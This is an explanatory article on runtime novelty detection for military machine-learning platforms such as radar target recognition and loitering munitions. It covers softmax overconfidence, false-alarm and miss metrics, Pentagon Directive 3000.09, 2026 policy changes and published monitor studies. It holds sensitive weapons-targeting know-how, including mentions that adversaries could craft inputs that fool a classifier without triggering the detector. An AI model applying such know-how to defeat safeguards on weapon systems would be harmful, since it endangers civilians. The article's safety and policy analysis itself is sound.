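# On-board out-of-distribution detection as a per-input safeguard on military platforms

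## What an on-board novelty check does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data it was trained on. On a drone, missile, vehicle or sensor, software called a novelty detector runs beside the model, scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. The platform can then withhold the model's answer, alert an operator or switch to a simpler mode. Without such a check, an ordinary classifier returns an answer for any input.

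MSTAR, a set of radar images for vehicle recognition that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s, covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the ZIL-131 truck and a bulldozer. Modern networks identify about 99% of its standard test images correctly. But a network trained on these ten types has ten outputs, and none of them stands for "something else". If the radar passes over a fire engine, the network will report one of the ten, quite possibly with high confidence. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and VS, 2022) treats this as the normal state of military target recognition, since existing algorithms are built on the assumption that the classes in service are the same as those in training.

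Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a similar problem on a newer radar dataset with 40 civilian vehicle types. Thirty types had training images at the radar viewing angle used in the test, while the other ten had training images only from an angle 45° away. The network identified only 9.0% of the images of those ten types correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the thirty, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. When no type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding those images for most types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. The network that scored 9.0% on the ten types scored 69% on the other thirty, and a user would have had little reason to distrust it. The ten types were not new to the network, though, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the fire engine. Shaya also describes the errors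 as confident but does not report confidence values, so that claim needs other evidence.

### Why confidence can stay high

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into percentages by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The percentages therefore add up to 100 whatever the input. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67%. It also gets 67% with logits of −8, −9 and −10, although every class now fits far worse, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. With wider gaps, as in logits of 10, 5 and 0, the top class gets 99%. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which ranks the known classes against one another without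 showing whether any of them fits.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the gaps between logits can grow without limit in networks built from ReLU units. These units pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. An input scaled up far enough in almost any direction stays inside a single linear piece, where the gaps grow in proportion to the distance and confidence in one class approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. For a camera or an imaging radar, it therefore explains why a network tends to be highly confident far from its training data but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

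In Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. But when a randomly chosen digit was compared with a randomly chosen noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Confidence therefore worked tolerably as a novelty score in this experiment, even though it was useless as a probability of being right.

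Noise is an easy case, known as far OOD. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and they are the ones a military user is likely to care about. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. Of the unfamiliar aircraft it classified with at least 90% confidence, a simple confidence threshold accepted 87% as known types, even though the threshold rejected nearly half of the images of known aircraft. With an older, weaker image encoder, it accepted 48%. The stronger encoder had raised accuracy on the known aircraft from 10% to 50%, so a better classifier does not remove the need for a separate check and may make confident errors more frequent.

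### From input to response

For each input, the detector computes a novelty score, and software flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. (Here a higher score means a less familiar input, though some papers reverse the scale.) *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the check as a statistical hypothesis test on a single sample. The starting assumption is that the input came from the training distribution, and a sufficiently extreme score overturns it. Almost any function of the input can serve as the score, including the classifier's confidence or the input's distance from the training data, as measured inside the network. Developers can set the threshold without any OOD examples by scoring a large batch of familiar inputs and choosing the value that only, say, 5% of them exceed.

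The flag protects people only if it triggers a response, and choosing that response is a separate design decision. The model can abstain, in which case the drone over the fire engine reports a vehicle of unknown type. The system can alert an operator and send them the image. The platform can also fall back to a different behaviour, for instance by breaking off an automated approach and returning to a holding pattern under conventional control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the alert and the fallback with reduced performance as the typical responses at run time.

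Some unfamiliar inputs can be identified without a learned detector. A radar platform usually records the angle from which it took an image. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and deferring to an analyst when the gap is large.

A flag means that an input is unfamiliar, but the classifier may still identify it correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a radar example in which a detector was set to treat about 1% of a reference set as outliers. It marked between 45% and 94% of the images in a related set as outliers, depending on the model and setting, yet the classifiers did very well on average on that related set. A platform that abstained on every flag would have discarded many correct identifications. A novelty detector can also fail to flag an input that the classifier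 gets wrong, such as an ordinary-looking image that is ambiguous between two known vehicles.

### New objects, new conditions, new meanings

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that "OOD" covers anything from a statistical shift in the raw input to a fundamental change in its content. Which of these has happened matters a good deal to someone building a check.

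The fire engine is a new kind of object, and the model has no label for it. Making the model more robust can't produce the correct answer, so abstaining is about the best it can do. Researchers can simulate this by withholding classes from training. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained radar classifiers on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and used the other three as OOD inputs. Detection of the withheld types improved markedly with more training examples per known type, but detection of other OOD imagery barely changed.

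Under covariate shift, the correct label is still on the classifier's list but the object looks different, as when a T-72 is covered in snow. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes including nightfall, heavier fog than the designers expected, a blurred camera and a software module that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. When Shaya trained a network on vehicles in simple scenes and tested it in cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy to 31%, so the network had learned partly from the ground the vehicles stood on.

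The correct label for an input can also change. For example, an armed group might take over a fleet of white pickup trucks that a model's developers had labelled as civilian. The trucks look the same as they did last month, but the label is now wrong. This is concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. A novelty detector cannot detect it because it checks only whether inputs are unusual. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the general point that monitoring inputs gives no signal when their distribution stays the same. Only outside information, such as intelligence or confirmed outcomes, can reveal the change.

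The vocabulary is not settled. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the arrival of a new class from a change in what a label means, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call both "semantic shift". Whether an object counts as a new class also depends on the model's label list. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which tested models on military imagery, merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into the single class "vehicle". An unfamiliar tank would be an unusual example of a known class for a model with that list, but a new class for the MSTAR classifier.

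### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 familiar inputs and 50 OOD inputs, with these results:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| OOD inputs | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the check flags, 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it doesn't flag, 15 in 50, or 30%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but tends to increase the miss rate.

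Neither rate gives the chance that a particular flag is genuine. In the table, 35 of the 85 flags (41%) are genuine. If only 5 OOD inputs had appeared alongside the 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector at the same threshold would have produced three or four genuine flags and 50 false ones.

Research papers usually report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toy test contains 50,000 such pairs. In 33,250 of them (35 × 950), the OOD input lies above the threshold and the familiar one below it, so the order is right. In 750 (15 × 50), the order is wrong. In the remaining 16,000, both inputs fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order is unknown,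 and the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.665 to 0.985. Conversely, a published AUROC does not determine the false alarm and miss rates a crew will experience at the threshold their platform uses.

### One input now, or a fleet's inputs over weeks

A per-input check has to assess the fire engine while it is still in the drone's view. Drift is a lasting change in the data a fielded model receives, so people tracking it can wait to pool inputs from many platforms and compare the whole batch with the training data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard tools, which are statistical tests that compare two samples of inputs or, for a change in what the labels mean, two samples of prediction errors. Comparing errors requires the correct answers, which may come late or never after a strike.

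Pooling inputs makes a distribution shift easier to detect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and ran it on another with the same categories, where its accuracy dropped from 98% to 84%. Six methods that judged one photograph at a time reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, though most needed less than a millisecond per image. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the shift more often as the windows grew, and the best of them did so consistently with 16. But every photograph in those windows came from the new collection, whereas one fire engine among fifteen familiar vehicles would barely change its window's statistics. Conversely, as a lens slowly fouls, each image may stay under the per-input threshold while the average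 score rises for weeks. Per-input and window monitoring can use the same scores, but neither replaces the other.

The time available to respond to a novel input depends on the platform. A missile in its final approach has seconds and perhaps no link to an operator, while a surveillance drone can circle for another look and a ground vehicle can often stop. All of them carry a model that recognises people, vehicles or other objects in sensor data, and its answer affects what happens next. Many of these models must find an object in a wide scene before naming it, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* observes that most novelty detectors were designed for classifying whole images and very few for object detection. A check that scores only the objects the model has found can't flag one that the model never picked out of the background.

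Little is public about which fielded weapons carry a novelty detector, where their makers set the threshold, or how often the flags are right. The open evidence comes from research collections like MSTAR, civilian aerial photographs, and datasets of birds and aircraft. Anyone judging a particular weapon therefore needs its developer's false alarm and miss rates, measured on that weapon's sensor.

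## What weapons policy requires when a system cannot proceed as intended

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) requires these weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

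The policy calls for operator input "before continuing", so a weapon that warns its operator but keeps flying towards the target while the operator reads the warning does not comply. If the operator can't be reached, the only option is to terminate the engagement.

### From a timer to a check on conditions

A commander might send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, to attack T-72 tanks in a particular valley for 40 minutes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required a weapon to stop or ask an operator before continuing if it could not complete its attack within the intended time. A timer could have enforced that limit. The 2023 version keeps the rule and adds a limit on area, which the munition can check with a satellite navigation receiver and a stored map as long as nobody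 jams the signal.

The 2023 wording also adds the environmental and operational constraints, which no single instrument measures. If the munition's model was trained on summer images and snow has since fallen, the timer and the map will not reveal the change. The change is visible in the camera image, and a novelty detector is one way to notice it. Unlike the 2012 wording, the 2023 wording therefore gives developers a reason to fit one.

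Two smaller edits also affect the design. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, while the 2023 text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will. A detector that misses some unfamiliar inputs cannot ensure this behavior, but it might contribute to sufficient confidence, depending on how much the reviewers require. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. The 2023 text omits this rule. A weapon designed to choose its own targets in that situation would instead count as autonomous, and its developers would normally need senior approval.

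### Does an unfamiliar input trigger the rule?

The wording covers snow if the commander's constraints include the weather. It is a poor fit for the fire engine from the previous section, because the munition has misidentified the vehicle but can still complete an attack on it in the right valley, at the right time and on a clear day.

Other parts of the directive cover that fault. Weapons must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and the glossary lists decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. The most important failures are unintended engagements, in which force is used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. For weapons that need senior approval, reviewers must also verify before formal development that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. These provisions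 are the main policy basis for a check for new kinds of object. A developer who wants the stop-or-ask rule to apply as well can include the novelty detector in the weapon's constraints, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that the detector has not flagged.

The glossary also limits how cautious the check can be. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and it explicitly does not mean "never engaging targets". False alarms are therefore a compliance problem too. A detector that flagged half of all real T-72s would prevent many mistakes, but it could leave the munition unable to carry out its mission.

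### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not mention novelty detectors, miss rates, false alarm rates or response times. A programme could try to satisfy the stop-or-ask rule with a map boundary, a ban on flying in bad weather and an operator who approves every dive. The Department of Defense leaves the numbers to its officials. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI.

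The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. If an unarmed surveillance drone labels the fire engine a BMP-2 and passes the vehicle's position to the crew of an armed drone, the directive does not cover the model that made the mistake. It applies to the armed drone, but the operator could select the fire engine as a target and still comply with every rule on semi-autonomous weapons. A check on the armed drone would catch the error only if that drone ran its own model on its own images.

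According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. The directive could then cover software that generates target lists, though it might still not cover a sensor drone that only labels what it detects.

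### Testing, governability and monitoring

Section 3 of the directive sets the testing rules for every weapon it covers, whatever the procurement route. Testers must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements don't cover unfamiliar inputs, a weapon can pass without being tested on any, so before testing begins the developer has to write down what the detector must do.

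Testers must also confirm that the weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For example, a fleet might collect images of snow-covered tanks that its detectors have flagged and retrain the model on them. Retraining can change the novelty scores as well as the labels, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Changes made after initial operational testing require appropriate retesting to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The directive does not list those features, so a programme that relies on a novelty detector would do well to name the detector as one.

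Adding a detector can create more test work. The Department of Defense calls a system's status its "operating state" and the record of how it can move between states its "state transition matrix." With a detector, a munition that used to search and attack may also pause for an operator or break off when the detector flags an input. Each new state needs its own testing, and the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may require new operational tests of the whole system if the matrix changes. Designing these states in from the start is cheaper than adding them to a finished weapon.

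The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department must build AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A novelty detector only partly supports this principle, because it reacts to unusual inputs, often before the system has misbehaved, and won't react when a model misbehaves on an ordinary input. The system still needs an off switch that works no matter how a fault is discovered.

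Two separate duties cover monitoring. For every weapon the directive covers, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that call for more testing. The second duty, which is closer to novelty detection, requires senior officials to verify, before certain autonomous weapons enter service, that a monitoring regime can identify and address changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This wording suggests tracking drift across a fleet over time more than stopping one munition, but stored novelty scores could serve both purposes.

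The second duty, senior review, applies to fewer systems. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are several kinds of operator-supervised defensive system, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the stop-or-ask rule or the testing rules in Section 3.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring is inconsistent in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, and four reported requirements that did not align with the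 department's responsible AI guidelines. The office that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. The survey sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### Turning the rule into requirements

The table below shows how a programme office might translate the directive into the numbers and procedure a tester needs for the loitering munition. The figures are invented, and a real programme would derive its own from the mission and the likely harm.

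| What the directive calls for | Requirement for the munition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements within environmental and operational constraints | Attack only in daylight, without snow cover, and only objects the detector has not flagged | Fly in listed and unlisted conditions, over listed and unlisted vehicles |
| Few unintended engagements | Miss rate below 5% on a specified set of unfamiliar vehicles, such as fire engines and buses | Count vehicles, not video frames |
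| Mission objectives still met | False alarm rate below 10% on T-72s in the listed conditions | Fly the same routes over real T-72s |
| Stop, or get operator input before continuing | After a flag, break off unless the operator approves in time | Trigger flags at several distances, with and without a reply |
| Transparent feedback on system status | Show the operator that the munition has stopped its attack, and why | Ask trained operators what the munition is doing |
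| Monitoring of data inputs | Store every novelty score with the time, place and sensor settings | Compare the stored record with a known flight |

The miss-rate requirement gives "sufficient confidence" a definite meaning. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of testing 59 different vehicles without a miss would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Testing 59 vehicles without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If one miss is acceptable, the test needs 93 vehicles. A hundred video frames of the same bus don't count as a hundred trials, because a detector that misses the bus in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The result also applies only to the kinds of vehicle in the test set, so the choice of that set matters at least as much as its size.

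The time limit depends on the munition's speed and the distances at which it can identify a target and break off. Suppose the munition dives at 50 metres per second, can first identify a vehicle from 1,000 metres away, and can break off no later than 200 metres away. It covers the 800 metres between those points in 16 seconds. If an operator needs 12 seconds to look at the image and answer, that leaves four seconds for the detector and the radio link. A flag that comes too late for the munition to turn away should count as a miss, even if the detector scored the image correctly.

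These requirements apply to the whole chain from image to response. If the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar vehicles but the munition breaks off its attack after only 90% of flags, it will break off for about 86% of unfamiliar vehicles. Testing the detector alone on stored images would not reveal this lower rate.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

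The memorandum pushes for speed, but it also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A detector linked to a fallback fits that definition well. "Robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A detector only stops the platform from acting on a bad answer; it doesn't help the model recognise a tank in snow, for example. If the new directive adopts this definition of robustness, developers may have to argue that a safe stop counts as performance, or show that the model itself works in conditions it was not designed for.

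The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could remotely change a detector's threshold, and so make a weapon stop more often, would probably break that rule unless the government had agreed to the change.

A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. He warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents, to get host countries to restrict American bases and overflights. Such manipulation is a harder test than the fire engine, because an adversary who chooses what the sensor sees can look for an input that fools the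 classifier without raising the novelty score. Trials with ordinary civilian vehicles won't show how often that would work.

Hegseth argues for moving faster on the grounds that slow approval also leads to deaths. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which also cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Two days earlier, he signed a memo on counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should now weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and approvers will issue interim permissions when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

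This argument is strong for a base under drone attack, where people go unprotected if a defence arrives a year late. The directive's own definition of failure also reflects the fact that refusing to engage has drawbacks. But another part of the memo creates a problem for novelty detectors. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services may not review it again unless a material change has made it riskier. A detector's error rates depend on the background and the sensor as well as on the target. Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy when familiar vehicles appeared in cluttered scenes instead of simple ones. A move from desert to forest should therefore count as a material change for a learned detector, even if the hardware and the threat are the same.

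The Pentagon has also been revising its views on the operator's role. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to choose what to strike. The Pentagon approved the doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly. It anticipates a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and raises the possibility of fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

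Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further operator input. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official goes further than that text, citing the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been "in the loop". If the AI starts the action and a person merely monitors it, the stop-or-ask rule becomes one of the few points at which the weapon itself must bring that person back into the decision, and it can do so only if an on-board system detects the problem.

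The doctrine also shows that an important revision can stay out of view for months. As one interviewee told Small Wars Journal, the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress. A developer working to the public 2023 text should ask the programme office whether that text is still in force.

### Britain and the Geneva talks

Britain's nearest counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it would cover the unarmed surveillance drone that the American directive does not.

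No treaty has a rule specifically for autonomous weapons that requires them to stop or ask a human when they cannot proceed as intended. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, most recently at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus of its 128 parties. The conference agreed only to a two-year process. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

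The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be directly relevant to models that give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. To apply it, states would have to agree on how much unpredictability to allow, and whether a weapon that usually detects an unfamiliar input and stops is predictable enough.

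## Deciding what the check must catch

A developer can design an on-board check to catch inputs unlike the training data, conditions outside those the system is approved for, or answers likely to be wrong. A check that does well at one of these can do badly at the others. Directive 3000.09 mainly addresses operating conditions and unintended engagements, while most research on novelty detectors measures how well they pick out images from a different source than the training set.

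Suppose a drone carries a vehicle classifier approved for daylight flights at heights of 20 to 50 metres. A T-72 in a colour absent from the training images is unlike the training data, but the drone may be within its approved conditions, at 30 metres at noon, and the classifier may still label the tank correctly. If the developers trained on images from heights of up to 80 metres, a tank seen from 60 metres is outside the approved conditions, even if the image resembles the training data and the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier can also mistake a T-72 for a BMP-2 in approved conditions, in an image much like its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

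Guérin and colleagues call inputs that a model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope", and argue that researchers should judge run-time checks by how well they catch these errors. One reason is that no clear boundary separates OOD inputs from the rest. As test images grew brighter, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and it is hard to say at which step the images became OOD. Errors are easier to define, since testers with the correct labels can count them.

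They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which always correctly identified whether an image came from the familiar set or the OOD set. In at least half of the 18 tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. The proportion depends on the mix of inputs and could be far higher in the field. If a drone sees 1,000 familiar vehicles and five unfamiliar fire engines, and its classifier mislabels 5% of the familiar vehicles, the classifier makes 55 errors, of which a perfect novelty detector would catch only the five on fire engines.

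The remedy also depends on the cause of the problem. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European cars. It wasn't built to read Chinese signs, so a driver in China shouldn't rely on it. If a European sign is rare and has few training images, developers need to collect more data. If the model failed to learn a sign despite adequate data, they need to train it differently.

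### Monitors that check the operating conditions

An operational design domain is the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and a design-domain monitor compares sensor readings with that list. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone used a model to detect people on the landing pad in images from a downward-facing camera, and would abort the landing if the model detected any. The drone could fly at heights of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 15 metres per second. The model's domain was narrower, with heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of the normal position and a geofence around part of an airfield.

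Each limit relates to something that affects the camera image. People cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, and tilting the camera changes how much of a person is visible. Outside the airfield, with its plain background, the images would include trees, streets and cars. The team set the numbers using the available training data and engineering judgement.

A monitor like this consists of a few comparisons, so engineers can verify it line by line. It runs before the model does, and it can show an operator which limit the drone has crossed. But it can't respond to anything its sensors don't measure, so it would miss a fire engine parked on the airfield at noon, which breaks none of the limits.

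Writing the list is also harder than checking it, because the safe range for one condition may depend on another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some of these interactions almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather. They derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped curve, whose value is near 1 for similar conditions and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The method combines the curves' values as 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, so values of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.7. A new condition is inside the domain if the combined value reaches a threshold. If a condition the developers marked as unacceptable scores too high, the method narrows the curves that contribute most.

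For example, a drone's test flights might have covered 50 metres at noon and 20 metres at dusk. A list with separate limits for height and light would permit 50 metres at dusk, which nobody has tried. The curves would exclude that combination if they were narrow enough. The developers still have to decide which recorded conditions were acceptable.

Torens and colleagues also checked the images themselves for brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and the amount of edges. They rejected very poor images using fixed limits, and unusual ones using the range of values in the training data. These statistics can reveal a dark or blurred picture, but they may not distinguish a fire engine from a truck, because the two can have similar brightness and edges.

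Detectors that use the classifier's internal features can respond to such differences in content. Features are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and a typical detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training does not encourage a network to learn features that don't help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A classifier that only has to separate tanks from trucks may likewise never learn what distinguishes a fire engine from a ZIL-131.

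A learned detector also complicates approval. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work because each would need its own training, assurance and design domain.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, sorts monitors by what they check. Design-domain monitors check operating conditions, usually with extra sensors. OOD monitors check the raw input for unusual properties. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the model's features or output for signs of an error. Most published novelty detectors are out-of-model-scope monitors under this scheme, because they use features or confidence scores. An unusual feature value could come from an unusual input or from a model error on an ordinary one.

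The researchers tried a simple monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a standard approach cone. The OOD monitor used the same four image statistics as the air-taxi drone. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the model's output values with the range of values for correct detections in training. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, didn't locate it precisely enough or reported one that wasn't there.

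Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the public training set lay inside the design domain's approach cone, and the researchers discarded the rest. The results below are percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Design-domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
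| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors rejected 48% of the errors. Their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Only 22% of the images that the design-domain monitor rejected were errors, hardly more than the 20% in the whole set. The out-of-model-scope monitor was more selective, and 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

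The design-domain monitor's result is less of a failure than it appears, because the monitor was meant to enforce the approach cone. The model worked beyond the cone much of the time, but a reviewer who had approved the system only inside the cone would count the monitor's rejections outside it as correct.

In a second test, the researchers added glare, blur, fog or noise to the images but left the position data unchanged, so the design-domain monitor had nothing to detect. With the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected about 6% of them. But the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image with the lightest noise, although the model was right on about 68% of them. With moderate frosted blur, the OOD monitor caught only about one error in six.

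The paper concludes that the monitors reject too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems. Every test image contained a runway, so the results don't show how the monitors would respond to a new kind of object.

### Does an unfamiliar input mean danger?

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, object that an OOD input need not make the system unsafe. The model may cope with it, or the rest of the system may tolerate the model's mistake. They demonstrate this with cartpole, a standard control problem of pushing a cart left and right to balance a pole hinged on top. They trained a small neural network to do this, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4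 units of the centre.

For each combination of settings, they averaged two measures over 100 simulations. The first was how closely the motion resembled motion in the training environment. The second was the safety margin, the smallest distance to either limit during the run. If the pole never leaned more than 5° and the cart never strayed more than 1 unit, the margin would be the smaller of 12 − 5 and 2.4 − 1, which is 1.4. In many settings the resemblance dropped sharply while the margin stayed high, so a novelty detector would have raised alarms over a system that was working safely. The controller performed well when the pole's mass changed, but tended to do worse with stronger gravity and certain pole lengths.

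Lin and colleagues instead predict the safety margin directly. A second model forecasts the system's next few states from its recent ones, and software calculates the margin along the forecast path. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for forecast error. The allowance grows when recent forecasts have overestimated the margin, and developers can retrain the forecaster on the cases it got badly wrong. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car that had lost five of its 21 laser range readings. The full method predicted 94% of the safety violations, compared with 48% for forecasts with no allowance or retraining, but the share of alarms that were genuine fell from nearly 100% to 76%.

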